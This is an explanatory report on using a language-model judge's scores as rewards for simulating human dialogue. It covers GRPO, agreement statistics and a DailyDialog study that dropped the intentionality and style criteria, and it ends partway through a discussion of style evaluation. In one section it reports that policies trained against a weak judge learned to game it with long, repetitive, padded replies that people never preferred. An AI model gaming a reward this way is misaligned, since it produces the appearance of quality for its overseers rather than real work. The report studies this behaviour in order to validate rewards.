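# Intentionality and style as judge-scored rewards in dialogue: why they can disagree with human raters, and how to validate them

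## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and how agreement is measured

Developers train many dialogue models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A short program can score arithmetic because each problem has a right answer. Conversation has no right answer to check replies against, so developers often prompt a second language model, the judge, to score them. The judge scores one or more criteria, each a named quality with a written definition. A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for scoring them.

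Intentionality and stylistic alignment are two such criteria, used when a model simulates what a real person would say next. Developers cut off a recorded conversation partway and have the model write the next turn. The person's actual next turn is the reference response. Intentionality measures whether the model's reply pursues the purpose the real speaker had, and stylistic alignment measures whether its wording sounds like that speaker.

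A judge's score for intentionality or style is a proxy reward, a number used in training in place of the quality the developers want. It is useful only to the extent that it tracks the ratings people would give the same replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) left both criteria out of their reward because the judge's scores agreed poorly with human ratings. How much poor agreement matters depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores and what the agreement figure measures.

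### From one reply to one number

The study by Gandhi and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday two-person conversations. In one of them a speaker's cat has run away and the speaker still hopes she will return. The other person's real next line was "I hope she does. Do you think you'll ever get another pet?" The policy, which is the model in training, receives the conversation up to that line and generates a reply of its own. Suppose it generates "Do you know where she went?" (One of the study's models did produce this, although the speaker had already answered the question.)

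The judge then scores the generated reply on each criterion in a separate call, with a prompt containing the reply, the reference response and that criterion. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a single call for all criteria, but found the reasoning from separate calls easier to interpret and debug. For training, they kept two criteria, semantic similarity (whether the reply has the same meaning and intent as the reference response) and information completeness (whether it preserves the relevant information). They scaled each score from 0 to 1 and added the two to get the reward. If the reply about the cat earned 0.4 for similarity and 0.1 for completeness (invented figures), its reward would be 0.5 out of a possible 2.

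Other projects combine criteria differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the judge give a yes or no on each criterion, and took a weighted share of the yeses:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. This form covers positive weights; the full version also gives credit for avoiding undesirable properties. With either method, the training algorithm gets only one number per reply, so it can't distinguish a point earned for good intent from one the judge awarded by mistake.

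### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the policy from these numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward, then checks whether each reply did better or worse than that estimate. GRPO doesn't need that network because it samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 replies per question, and Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 per conversation.

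Each reply then gets an advantage, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

The update makes tokens (the word fragments a model generates) more likely if they appear in replies with a positive advantage and less likely if they appear in replies with a negative one. A larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. A clipping rule limits the change by capping how much any single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and an optional penalty limits it further by growing as the policy moves away from an earlier copy of itself.

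So the reward of 0.5 for the reply about the cat doesn't by itself determine whether the update makes that reply more or less likely. If the other fifteen replies bring the group's mean to 0.8, the reply becomes less likely. If they bring it to 0.3, the reply becomes more likely. In a group of two, only which reply scored higher matters, not the size of the gap, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out. *RePO* (2025) notes a further limitation: if every reply in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

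Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a group whose rewards run from 0.50 to 0.52 produces advantages about as large as a group whose rewards run from 0 to 1, even if the small differences are only noise in the judge. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected to this division because it gives extra weight to questions where rewards barely vary. It proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The variant also drops a division by reply length, which had favored short replies among the good ones and long replies among the bad. Gandhi and colleagues list "DR-GRPO" as their loss type, but according to the documentation of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the software they used, the loss type governs only the division by length, and a separate setting controls the division by the standard deviation. Their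 published table of settings gives only the loss type, so it doesn't show whether they divided by the standard deviation.

Adding up criterion scores before comparing replies gives the most influence to the criterion whose scores vary most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that, for criteria that vary independently and in the limit of a large group, the correlation between a criterion and the advantage equals the criterion's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two criteria have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the first correlates with the advantage at 0.32 and the second at 0.95, even though the developer weighted them equally. In the same paper, a model trained to translate English into readable Japanese raised its readability score by no longer writing in Japanese. By the same formula, if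 a judge gives nearly every reply a middling score for intentionality, intentionality will have little influence on the update.

### Six replies and five measures

Suppose the policy has written six replies to one conversation, and a person and a judge each score them for intentionality from 1 to 5. The judge's score is always one point higher than the person's.

| Reply | Human score | Judge score | Human score minus group mean | Judge score minus group mean |
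|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| E | 3 | 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| F | 4 | 5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Exact agreement, the share of replies on which the two scores are identical, is zero here. This measure is harsh on any scale with several steps, so *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation, gives more weight to agreement within one point, which would be 100% in this example.

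**Pearson correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The formula uses only each score's distance from that rater's mean, so adding a constant to every judge score leaves r unchanged. Multiplying every judge score by a positive number also leaves it unchanged. In the table, r is exactly 1. **Spearman correlation** applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores, with tied replies sharing their average rank. It measures how closely the two raters agree on the order of the replies, and it is also 1 here.

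**Cohen's kappa** starts from exact matches and corrects them for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed share of matches is pₒ, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. For the six replies, pₒ is 0 and pₑ is 0.22, so kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. If the penalty grows as the square of the distance between the two scores, kappa for the same six pairs is 0.65. The choice of measure can also change the verdict on a real judge. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scoring on five levels matched the experts' consensus exactly on only 66.7% of items, but its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range the experts reached with one another.

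**Krippendorff's alpha** works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same reply, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it extends to more than two raters, which is one reason *Tiny Moves* (2026) gives for using it to check a judge. The user has to choose how to measure the distance between two scores. If any two different scores are equally far apart (nominal alpha), alpha for the six replies is −0.22. If distance grows with the number of steps between the scores (ordinal alpha), it is 0.61. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) shows the same effect with three people who rated a chatbot's correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on only 55.8% of items but reached an ordinal alpha of 0.687, because many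 of their disagreements were between neighboring scores.

**Intraclass correlation**, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = V(replies) / [V(replies) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

V(raters) is the variance from some raters being more generous overall, and V(residual) is whatever remains. This is the absolute-agreement version; the consistency version omits V(raters). In the example the three variances are 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.69 and the consistency ICC is 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both, because a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

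For the same pair of raters and the same six replies, agreement ranges from −0.29 to 1 depending on the measure. Readers therefore can't tell much from a report that a judge "agrees with humans" unless they know which measure was used.

### Which kind of agreement training depends on

The last two columns of the table show that GRPO gives every reply the same push whether the judge or the human scores it. The judge scores every reply one point higher, which raises the group's mean by one point too, and the difference cancels. *ViRA* (2026) states the general rule that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Dr. GRPO cancels the added constant but not the multiplication, so a judge that spreads its scores twice as widely doubles the advantages. For a reward compared within a group, correlation is therefore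 the relevant kind of agreement, and exact agreement can be zero without harm.

High exact agreement does not guarantee a useful reward. If a human gives five of six replies a 3 and the sixth a 5, while the judge gives all six a 3, they match on 83% of the replies. But the policy learns nothing from these scores because the judge missed the only difference in the group.

Exact agreement still matters when a developer sets a threshold. A rule that keeps replies scoring 4 or more would keep only F on the human's scores, but D, E and F on the judge's. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, the threshold is the pass mark in German grading. *BenGER* reports the average size of the judge's errors and a kappa for pass or fail alongside the correlations, because a judge with a constant offset can have a high r even when its scores are far from the human scores.

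But an offset cancels only if it is the same for every reply in the group. If the judge overrates reply A by one more point, perhaps because A is long, and scores the others as before, the group's mean rises from 3.5 to 3.67. A's distance below the mean shrinks from 1.5 to 0.67, and every other reply drops by 0.17 relative to the mean, although its own score is unchanged. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this spillover by having the same judge score fixed groups of replies twice. Differences between the two scorings shifted the group's advantages jointly, and in some cases the two resulting policy updates pointed in partly opposite directions.

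Researchers usually compute a judge's correlation over replies to many prompts pooled together, whereas GRPO compares replies to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured correlation both ways on 5,000 prompts with four candidate replies each. The judge's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over the pool but only 0.27 within prompts. Some prompts get better replies than others overall, and a judge that detects this can have a respectable pooled correlation even if it isn't very good at ranking the replies to any one prompt. Coarse scoring added to the problem, because the judge could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of the pairs it compared were ties. Picking the judge's top-scored reply captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice.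 Landesberg tested selection, not training, but the finding probably applies to GRPO too, since subtracting the group's mean removes the differences between prompts that inflated the pooled correlation.

### Reliability and validity

The panel, the people whose ratings serve as the human standard, also adds noise to all of these figures. Reliability is how consistent repeated or independent ratings of the same replies are, while validity is whether the ratings measure the quality they are named after. High agreement between a judge and a panel does not establish validity if both use a definition that misses the intended quality. For example, when Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare a model before and after training, the judges preferred the trained version when they followed the rubric and the untrained version when they rated overall quality without it.

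## The dialogue experiment that dropped both criteria

Gandhi and colleagues trained models to predict what a person will say next in a conversation, reasoning that good predictions require some grasp of what the speaker intends and believes. They compared two training signals: a judge's score for how closely a generated reply matched the real one, and the probability the model gave to the real reply. They tried each signal with and without a written chain of reasoning before the reply, which made four training conditions. They considered including intentionality and stylistic alignment in the judge's score, but dropped both after they did poorly in a check against human ratings.

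### Conversations written for English learners

The policy in all four conditions was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters. Gandhi and colleagues cut each DailyDialog conversation at every turn, so a conversation of n turns became n − 1 examples, each with one line to predict. The 11,118 training conversations gave 76,052 examples, and the 1,000 validation conversations gave 7,069. The examples identified the speakers only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", with no description of either.

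Li, Su and colleagues (2017) collected the dialogues in *DailyDialog* from websites where learners practice English. The "real speaker" in these examples is therefore a character, and the reference response is a line that an author wrote for that character. A conversation averages 7.9 turns of 14.6 tokens each, so each character speaks about four short lines, which provide very little evidence of anyone's personal style.

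Li and colleagues also had three experts label the intention of every turn as one of four classes: giving information, asking a question, directing someone to act, or committing to act. They then tried a crude early version of the intentionality criterion, checking whether a reply found by a search method had the same class as the real reply. The classes matched 46.3% of the time, but a system that always gave information would have done about as well, because 45.2% of all turns in the collection give information. Li and colleagues warned against assuming that a higher match means a better reply. The intentionality criterion is more ambitious because it scores how well two particular lines share a purpose.

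### Choosing the criteria and the judge

Gandhi and colleagues based four candidate criteria on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice: intentionality, style, semantic similarity and information completeness. In his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, Grice argued that people understand each other by assuming that speakers cooperate, for example by saying as much as the listener needs and no more, staying relevant and being clear. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain which of these principles each criterion came from.

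The researchers tested three possible judges on 50 human-annotated samples from the training set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are small open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.5 is a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. Claude was the strongest, but even after extensive work on the prompts, its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The correlations were above 0.5 for semantic similarity and information completeness, the two criteria the researchers kept.

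Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model as the untrained policy, as the training judge instead of Claude, citing Claude's cost and rate limits. Scoring 16 replies on two criteria in separate calls takes 32 calls per conversation. Over 100 samples, Qwen's scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 on both of the criteria they kept.

The reward still covers intention in part, because its definition of semantic similarity includes both "meaning and intent". But a reply can match the intent of the original without matching its meaning. In one test conversation a child is ill, and the mother's real reply is that the child has a rash and should see the doctor, followed by a question about a bruise. One of the trained models produced "I'll call the doctor. Don't worry. I'll stay home with you today." Gandhi and colleagues praise this reply for capturing the mother's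 intent. It would probably score well on intentionality, since the speaker is looking after a sick child in both versions, but badly on information completeness, because it omits the rash and the bruise. A reward without intentionality gives such a reply less credit than the researchers did.

### Training on the two remaining criteria

The judge's reward rose throughout training. After 1,000 steps, the policy that reasoned before replying reached about 1.8 out of a possible 2, and the policy that replied directly reached about 1.4.

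Gandhi and colleagues also measured the log-probability each model gave to real replies it had not trained on, and had people compare generated replies with real ones. Both measures got worse under judge training.

| Model | Mean log-probability of real replies | Equivalent probability per token | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.50% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 1.2% | no wins |
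| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0.004% | no wins |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| Latent reasoning | −1.24 | 29% | 49.75% |

The probabilities in the third column are correct only if the log-probabilities are averages per token, which Gandhi and colleagues don't state. That is the only plausible reading, because if −3.56 referred to whole replies, the untrained policy would have had about a 1 in 35 chance of producing a typical 15-token line word for word.

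Log-probability can fall without the replies getting worse. A model that always gave the same excellent reply to a given conversation would assign almost no probability to any other reply, including the real one. The measure also favors the last two models in the table, since their training maximized it directly. For a model that reasons first, the probability of a reply depends on the reasoning before it. Gandhi and colleagues don't say what reasoning they put before the real replies when scoring them, so the gap between −4.4 and −10.2 is hard to interpret.

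The human comparison is better evidence. For each model, two annotators independently judged 100 conversations from the validation set. They saw the real reply and the generated one in random order, without labels, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would score about 50%. The untrained policy scored 36.5%, so the annotators often preferred its reply to the original. Neither version trained on the judge's reward won a single comparison. Sampling error in 100 conversations could not plausibly explain a drop that large.

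The ranking of the two best models is much less certain. Their win rates of 49.75% and 47.25% equal 99.5 and 94.5 wins out of 200 judgments, a difference of five. The fractions suggest that a tie counted as half a win. Gandhi and colleagues call the two results comparable.

Anyone repeating the judge training would find conflicting settings in the paper. The main text gives 0.001 as the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, while the appendix gives 0.01. The main text describes rewards after 1,000 steps, but the appendix reports 800 steps of training. The paper also reports only one result per condition, with no spread over repeated runs. These problems are unlikely to reverse a result as lopsided as zero wins, but they make the 0.4-point difference in reward between the two judge-trained policies less certain.

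### Training on the real replies instead

Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler of the two alternatives, trains the model to assign a higher probability to each real reply given the conversation before it. It does not use a judge.

Adding reasoning makes this harder. The model samples its reasoning one token at a time, and the training algorithm can't send a gradient back through those discrete choices. Gandhi and colleagues therefore treated the reasoning as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the conversation x and the real reply y. If z is the reasoning, the probability of the real reply is an average over everything the model might have written for z:

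p(y|x) = E[p(y|x,z)]

Maximizing the logarithm of this average directly is unstable. They maximized the average of the logarithms instead, which can never be larger:

E[log p(y|x,z)] ≤ log p(y|x)

Suppose, in an invented example, that the model is equally likely to write two chains of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is −1.61. Training raises the average of the logarithms, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average, the quantity the researchers care about.

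The resulting update has two parts. One is ordinary fine-tuning with the reasoning included in the context, which makes the real reply more likely after the model's reasoning. The other uses log p(y|x,z) as a reward for the reasoning, so reasoning is rewarded for making the real reply easier to predict, regardless of how thoughtful it looks. As in GRPO, each chain's reward counts relative to the mean of its group of 16. In the invented example, the better chain has a reward of −0.92, which is 0.69 above the mean, so the update makes that chain more likely.

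With this objective, the log-probability of real replies rose from −2.4 to about −1.3 in the first 100 steps and then leveled off. Stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model made training collapse, so Gandhi and colleagues removed the penalty. They also clipped extreme rewards to keep outliers from destabilizing the updates. They report these as observations from development, not controlled comparisons. The result also depends on the setup. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the objective without its fine-tuning part, and it did worse on a judge's scores than two judge-based rewards did.

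DailyDialog gives the models trained on real replies an unfair advantage, because some of its evaluation conversations also appear in the training set. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, found that 101 of the 1,000 validation conversations and 134 of the 1,000 test conversations exactly duplicate training ones. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (2022) also counted two conversations of the same length as duplicates if at least three turns matched, and found 177 in the validation set and 228 in the test set. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (2022) questions whether DailyDialog is fit for benchmarking at all because of such overlap.

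Gandhi and colleagues apparently left the duplicates in. *FineD-Eval* (2022) reports 87,170 utterances in the full training set and 8,069 in the full validation set. Subtracting one utterance per conversation, for the opening line that doesn't have to be predicted, gives exactly their 76,052 training and 7,069 validation examples.

The overlap is too small to explain the results, though. In the worst case for supervised fine-tuning, the model memorized all 228 overlapping test conversations and gave every token in them a probability of 1. If those conversations are of ordinary length, its average on the rest would be −2.23 instead of −1.72, still far better than the untrained policy's −3.56. In the human comparison, a memorized reply would be identical to the real one and would presumably tie with it. If that happened in 17.7% of the comparisons, the win rate on the others would be 46.7%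 instead of 47.25%.

### How the policies got high scores

The replies that earned these rewards were not subtle. Gandhi and colleagues list several habits that the policies developed during judge training:

- very long replies
- needless restatement of details from the conversation
- superfluous clarifying questions
- several alternative lines in one reply, with the extra ones in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns

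In the published examples, the policy without reasoning produces an implausibly long monologue full of side issues and repeated statements. The policy with reasoning is excessively polite and keeps affirming what the other speaker says. The 1,024-token limit left plenty of room for this, since a typical real line has about 15 tokens.

Most of the habits break Grice's principle of quantity, which says that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The reward's measure of information completeness, as Gandhi and colleagues describe it, covers only the first requirement, so a reply that contains everything in the reference response can satisfy it fully even if it adds a paragraph of other material. Semantic similarity should have penalized the extra paragraph, but with this judge the penalty was evidently too weak.

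Filters caught some of the simpler tricks. A reward based on length brought new ones. All of the tricks worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the failure belongs to the particular judge, a model no larger than the policy it was scoring. How far a stronger judge would have held up over a full training run is unknown, because Gandhi and colleagues never trained against Claude. (The general reasons why optimization finds such weaknesses come later, with the effects of training on an imperfect criterion.)

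They also did not train a policy on intentionality or style. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a correlation of 0.34 is too low for a usable reward, or that leaving the two criteria out helped. Semantic similarity and information completeness passed the check that intentionality and style failed, but training on them still produced replies that people never preferred, so passing the check does not guarantee that a criterion will be useful as a reward.

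### How much 50 samples can establish

A correlation computed from 50 samples is only an estimate, and another 50 would give a different one. The usual way to put a range around it is to transform r with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its sampling error roughly normal, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and transform back:

tanh(atanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

With n = 50, the standard error is 1/√47, or 0.146. For intentionality, atanh 0.34 is 0.354, so the range is 0.068 to 0.640 on the transformed scale, or 0.07 to 0.56 when transformed back.

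| Observed correlation | 95% range with 50 samples |
|---|---|
| 0.34 (intentionality) | 0.07 to 0.56 |
| 0.35 (style) | 0.08 to 0.57 |
| 0.50 (the level both kept criteria exceeded) | 0.26 to 0.68 |

Claude's true correlation with the annotators on intentionality could be close to zero or higher than 0.5. The ranges for the dropped and kept criteria mostly overlap.

Overlapping ranges don't prove that two correlations are equal, so the difference needs its own test. On the transformed scale, 0.34 and 0.50 are 0.195 apart. If the two correlations came from separate sets of 50 samples, the standard error of that difference would be 0.206, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Gandhi and colleagues report only that the kept criteria exceeded 0.5, so the real gap may be wider. But even a correlation of 0.6 would not differ significantly from 0.34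 by the conventional threshold. A study of this design would need about 400 samples per criterion to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.34 and 0.50.

This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty if all four criteria were scored on the same 50 samples, as they seem to have been. Quirks of the sample can then push both correlations up or down together, which makes the difference between them more stable than either one. The right analysis would repeatedly draw 50 samples with replacement from the original 50, recompute both correlations each time, and count how often their order flips. That requires the individual scores, which the published study does not include.

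The reported correlations may also be too high. Gandhi and colleagues reached them after extensive prompt engineering and singled out the best of three judges. If they revised the prompts while looking at the same 50 samples, some of the agreement is specific to those samples and would shrink on new ones. They don't mention using a separate set for the final measurement. This concern applies equally to the kept and dropped criteria.

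Dropping intentionality and style was a reasonable precaution, given the weak evidence that a judge can score them. But 50 samples are too few to show that these two criteria are harder for a judge to score than the two that stayed.

### From Claude's scores to the training judge's

The correlations with human ratings given in the study's text are for Claude's scores, but the rewards came from Qwen. The argument for using Qwen therefore relies on two correlations, one between people's scores and Claude's and the other between Claude's and Qwen's. Both are above 0.5, but they don't establish that Qwen's scores correlate reasonably well with people's, because correlation isn't transitive.

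A proof in the LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* shows how loose the connection is. Rescale the human scores H, Claude's scores C and Qwen's scores Q so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a is the correlation between H and C, and b the correlation between Q and C, then each of the other two sets of scores splits into a part that follows Claude and a remainder that doesn't:

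H = aC + √(1 − a²) · E₁

Q = bC + √(1 − b²) · E₂

Multiplying the two and averaging gives the correlation between people and Qwen:

r(H,Q) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · r(E₁,E₂)

If a and b are both 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people is 0.25 + 0.75 · r(E₁,E₂). The correlation between the remainders, r(E₁,E₂), can be anything from −1 to 1, so Qwen's correlation with people can be anything from −0.5 to 1. It is certain to be positive only if both links are stronger than about 0.71, or if one is strong enough to make up for a weaker one.

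Qwen's correlation with people depends on whether Qwen and the annotators depart from Claude in the same direction. If their departures are unrelated, the correlation is 0.25, which is also the average when nothing else is known about the three sets of scores. If the scores from people, Claude and Qwen are all equally noisy measures of one underlying quality, the departures correlate at one third and Qwen's correlation with people returns to 0.5. That is the optimistic case, and it may not be far off for ordinary replies at the start of training.

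It can't have lasted, because Qwen scored the long and repetitive replies higher than Claude did, while the annotators never preferred such replies to the real ones. By the end of training the remainders were probably negatively correlated, which would put Qwen's agreement with people below 0.25 and perhaps below zero, even if its agreement with Claude had not changed.

Each link also has sampling error. A correlation of 0.5 over 100 samples has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.63. The formula assumes that both links describe the same replies, but one figure comes from 50 samples and the other from 100.

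Qwen was one of the three judges that Gandhi and colleagues evaluated on the 50 human-annotated samples. They could have settled the question by comparing its scores directly with the human ones, rather than through Claude. In the text, they report a comparison with human scores only for Claude.

### What the study does not report

The paper and its appendices do not include the prompts for the four criteria. The paper defines semantic similarity and information completeness in one line each, but it doesn't define intentionality or style. A reader can't tell whether the annotators scored the purpose of the reply, how closely that purpose matched the reference response's, or how clearly the reply had a purpose at all. It is also unclear whether the annotators and Claude worked from the same wording. If they didn't, some of their disagreement over intentionality may come from answering different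 questions.

Gandhi and colleagues also don't give the rating scale, specify whether the correlations are Pearson or Spearman, or identify the model that wrote the 50 replies. They don't report whether any of the replies were to the same conversation, so the correlations may be pooled across conversations, which can overstate how well a judge ranks replies to a single prompt.

Two people carried out the win-rate comparison, but Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many rated the 50 samples or how well they agreed. This is the most serious omission, because without the level of agreement we can't tell whether Claude's correlation of 0.34 for intentionality is low. It would be poor if two people scoring the same replies correlated at 0.8, but nearly as good as a second person's if they correlated at 0.4.

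## What a rater must infer to score intention and style

Claude's correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings may partly reflect how much any rater, human or machine, has to infer before scoring intentionality or style. A rater can score information completeness by listing the facts in the reference response and looking for each one in the generated reply. To score intentionality, the rater has to infer why the real speaker gave the reference response, why someone would give the generated reply, and how similar those reasons are. To score style, the rater has to know how the speaker usually talks, which is hard to tell from a single line.

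### Working out a speaker's purpose

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice described how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. One of his examples is a driver who is out of petrol and hears from a passer-by that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the passer-by has only given a location, but the driver takes the remark to mean that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell. Grice's term for this unstated meaning is a conversational implicature. On his account, the driver could reach it as follows:

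1. The passer-by said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. People normally try to make their remarks relevant, and nothing suggests that this person isn't trying.
3. The remark is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and selling petrol.
4. The passer-by knows that I can work this out, and has done nothing to stop me.
5. So the passer-by wants me to think that the garage may be open.

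Only the first step can be read from the text. The others depend on the situation and on assumptions about the speaker, and the third can have more than one answer. Grice acknowledged that several different assumptions may make a remark cooperative, and he thought the implicature itself was indeterminate when the list of them is open-ended. Two raters can therefore follow his steps correctly and reach different readings.

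A purpose can be even harder to identify than an implicature, because speakers want listeners to recognize an implicature but may prefer to hide a purpose. For example, someone who changes the subject to cheer up a friend will do better if the friend doesn't realize why.

The real line in the conversation about the lost cat was "I hope she does. Do you think you'll ever get another pet?" It has at least three plausible purposes. The speaker may want to take the friend's mind off the loss, hint that the cat probably won't come back, or find out whether the friend would like a kitten. The table shows the intentionality scores, from 1 to 5, that a careful rater might give three generated replies under each reading. The replies and scores are invented.

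| Generated reply | Real line read as a distraction | Real line read as a hint that the cat is gone | Real line read as leading up to an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Come on, let's get some lunch." | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "She's been gone a long time now, hasn't she?" | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| "My sister's cat just had kittens." | 3 | 3 | 5 |

If one rater thinks the reference response was a distraction and another thinks it was a hint, their scores correlate at −1, even though both applied the same definition correctly. They disagree about what the speaker intended, so clearer instructions about the scale wouldn't help. Later turns often would, because a speaker who was leading up to an offer soon makes it, but examples that end at the reference response leave those turns out.

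The rater's task is even harder without the earlier turns. If Gandhi and colleagues gave their judge only the two replies and the criterion, the judge had to guess from the words "another pet" that an animal was missing.

This kind of ambiguity also appears in published research. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who defend bad behavior, and described the users' goals in phrases such as minimizing guilt, testing moral boundaries and seeking validation. All three goals fit the simulated user who asks, "Why should I care? The store has insurance."

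A generated reply may have no purpose for a rater to find. Cohen (2018) argued in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* that a network trained on human conversations can imitate a dialogue but not take part in one, because taking part requires intending to achieve something by communicating. The paper is deliberately opinionated and discusses the chatbots of 2018, and it may not describe current models. Raters can instead consider what a person would have meant by the same words, but then they are judging an imagined speaker, and different raters may imagine different speakers.

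### One reference response out of many

Even if a rater knows exactly why the speaker asked about another pet, the speaker could easily have said something else, such as asking whether the friend had put up posters. Under a strict reading of intentionality, a generated reply about posters deserves a low score because its purpose differs from that of the recorded line. Some raters will follow this reading, while others will be reluctant to mark down a sensible reply and will credit any purpose the speaker could plausibly have had. Unless the definition specifies which reading to use, the two groups will be scoring different things.

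The strict reading also has an odd consequence for simulation. Suppose that at this point in the conversation the speaker would offer comfort 50% of the time, suggest something practical 30% of the time and change the subject 20% of the time. A perfect simulator would have these purposes with the same frequencies, so the chance that its purpose matches that of the recorded line is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

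A model that always offers comfort matches 50% of the time, so it gets the higher average score even though it imitates the speaker less faithfully.

Content overlap has the same weakness, since a good reply may share no content with the recorded one. But raters can see whether two lines overlap, so they are likely to agree on the score even when it is unfair.

### Why style needs more than one line

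A person's style consists largely of how often they do certain things. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a small model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. Zhu described each character's style by its characteristic keywords and punctuation, its sentence structure, and its pragmatic tendencies, such as emotional tone and social stance. The measures of sentence structure include the shares of a character's lines that are questions, commands and fragments, and each share can only be 0% or 100% in a single line.

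A simple calculation shows how slowly evidence of a habit builds up. Suppose one speaker ends 30% of her turns with a question, another ends 10% of his that way, and a rater has to decide which of them produced a set of turns. A turn that ends with a question favors the first speaker by 3 to 1, and any other turn favors the second by 9 to 7. If the first speaker produced them all, the average evidence per turn on a logarithmic scale is:

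0.3 ln(3) + 0.7 ln(7/9) = 0.154

Each character has about four turns in a DailyDialog conversation. After that many turns, the typical odds in favor of the right speaker are only 1.8 to 1, compared with about 47 to 1 after 25 turns. Real speakers have many habits, so a rater has more to go on than these odds reflect. Still, Zhu used 25 lines to adapt the model to a new character, even though the method was designed for cases where examples are scarce.

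Style also has several dimensions, and a reply can match some and miss others. Suppose the real reply was "Nope. Ask Dave." The generated reply "I'm afraid I don't know." is about the right length but more formal and less direct. Another generated reply, "No clue, mate, but Dave's usually pretty good with that sort of thing.", has the right informality but is four times as long. A single score for stylistic alignment combines formality, length, directness and tone, and without instructions on how to weigh them, raters will weigh them differently. The second reply may also seem closer to the original because it mentions Dave, which has nothing to do with style.

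Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, measured how much the apparent recognition of style depends on differences in content. They gave various automatic measures a text by one author and two other texts, and tested whether each measure could pick the one closer in style. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They made the task progressively harder:

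- When the wrong text came from another author and a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a blog post, the best judge (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) was right 96.1% of the time.
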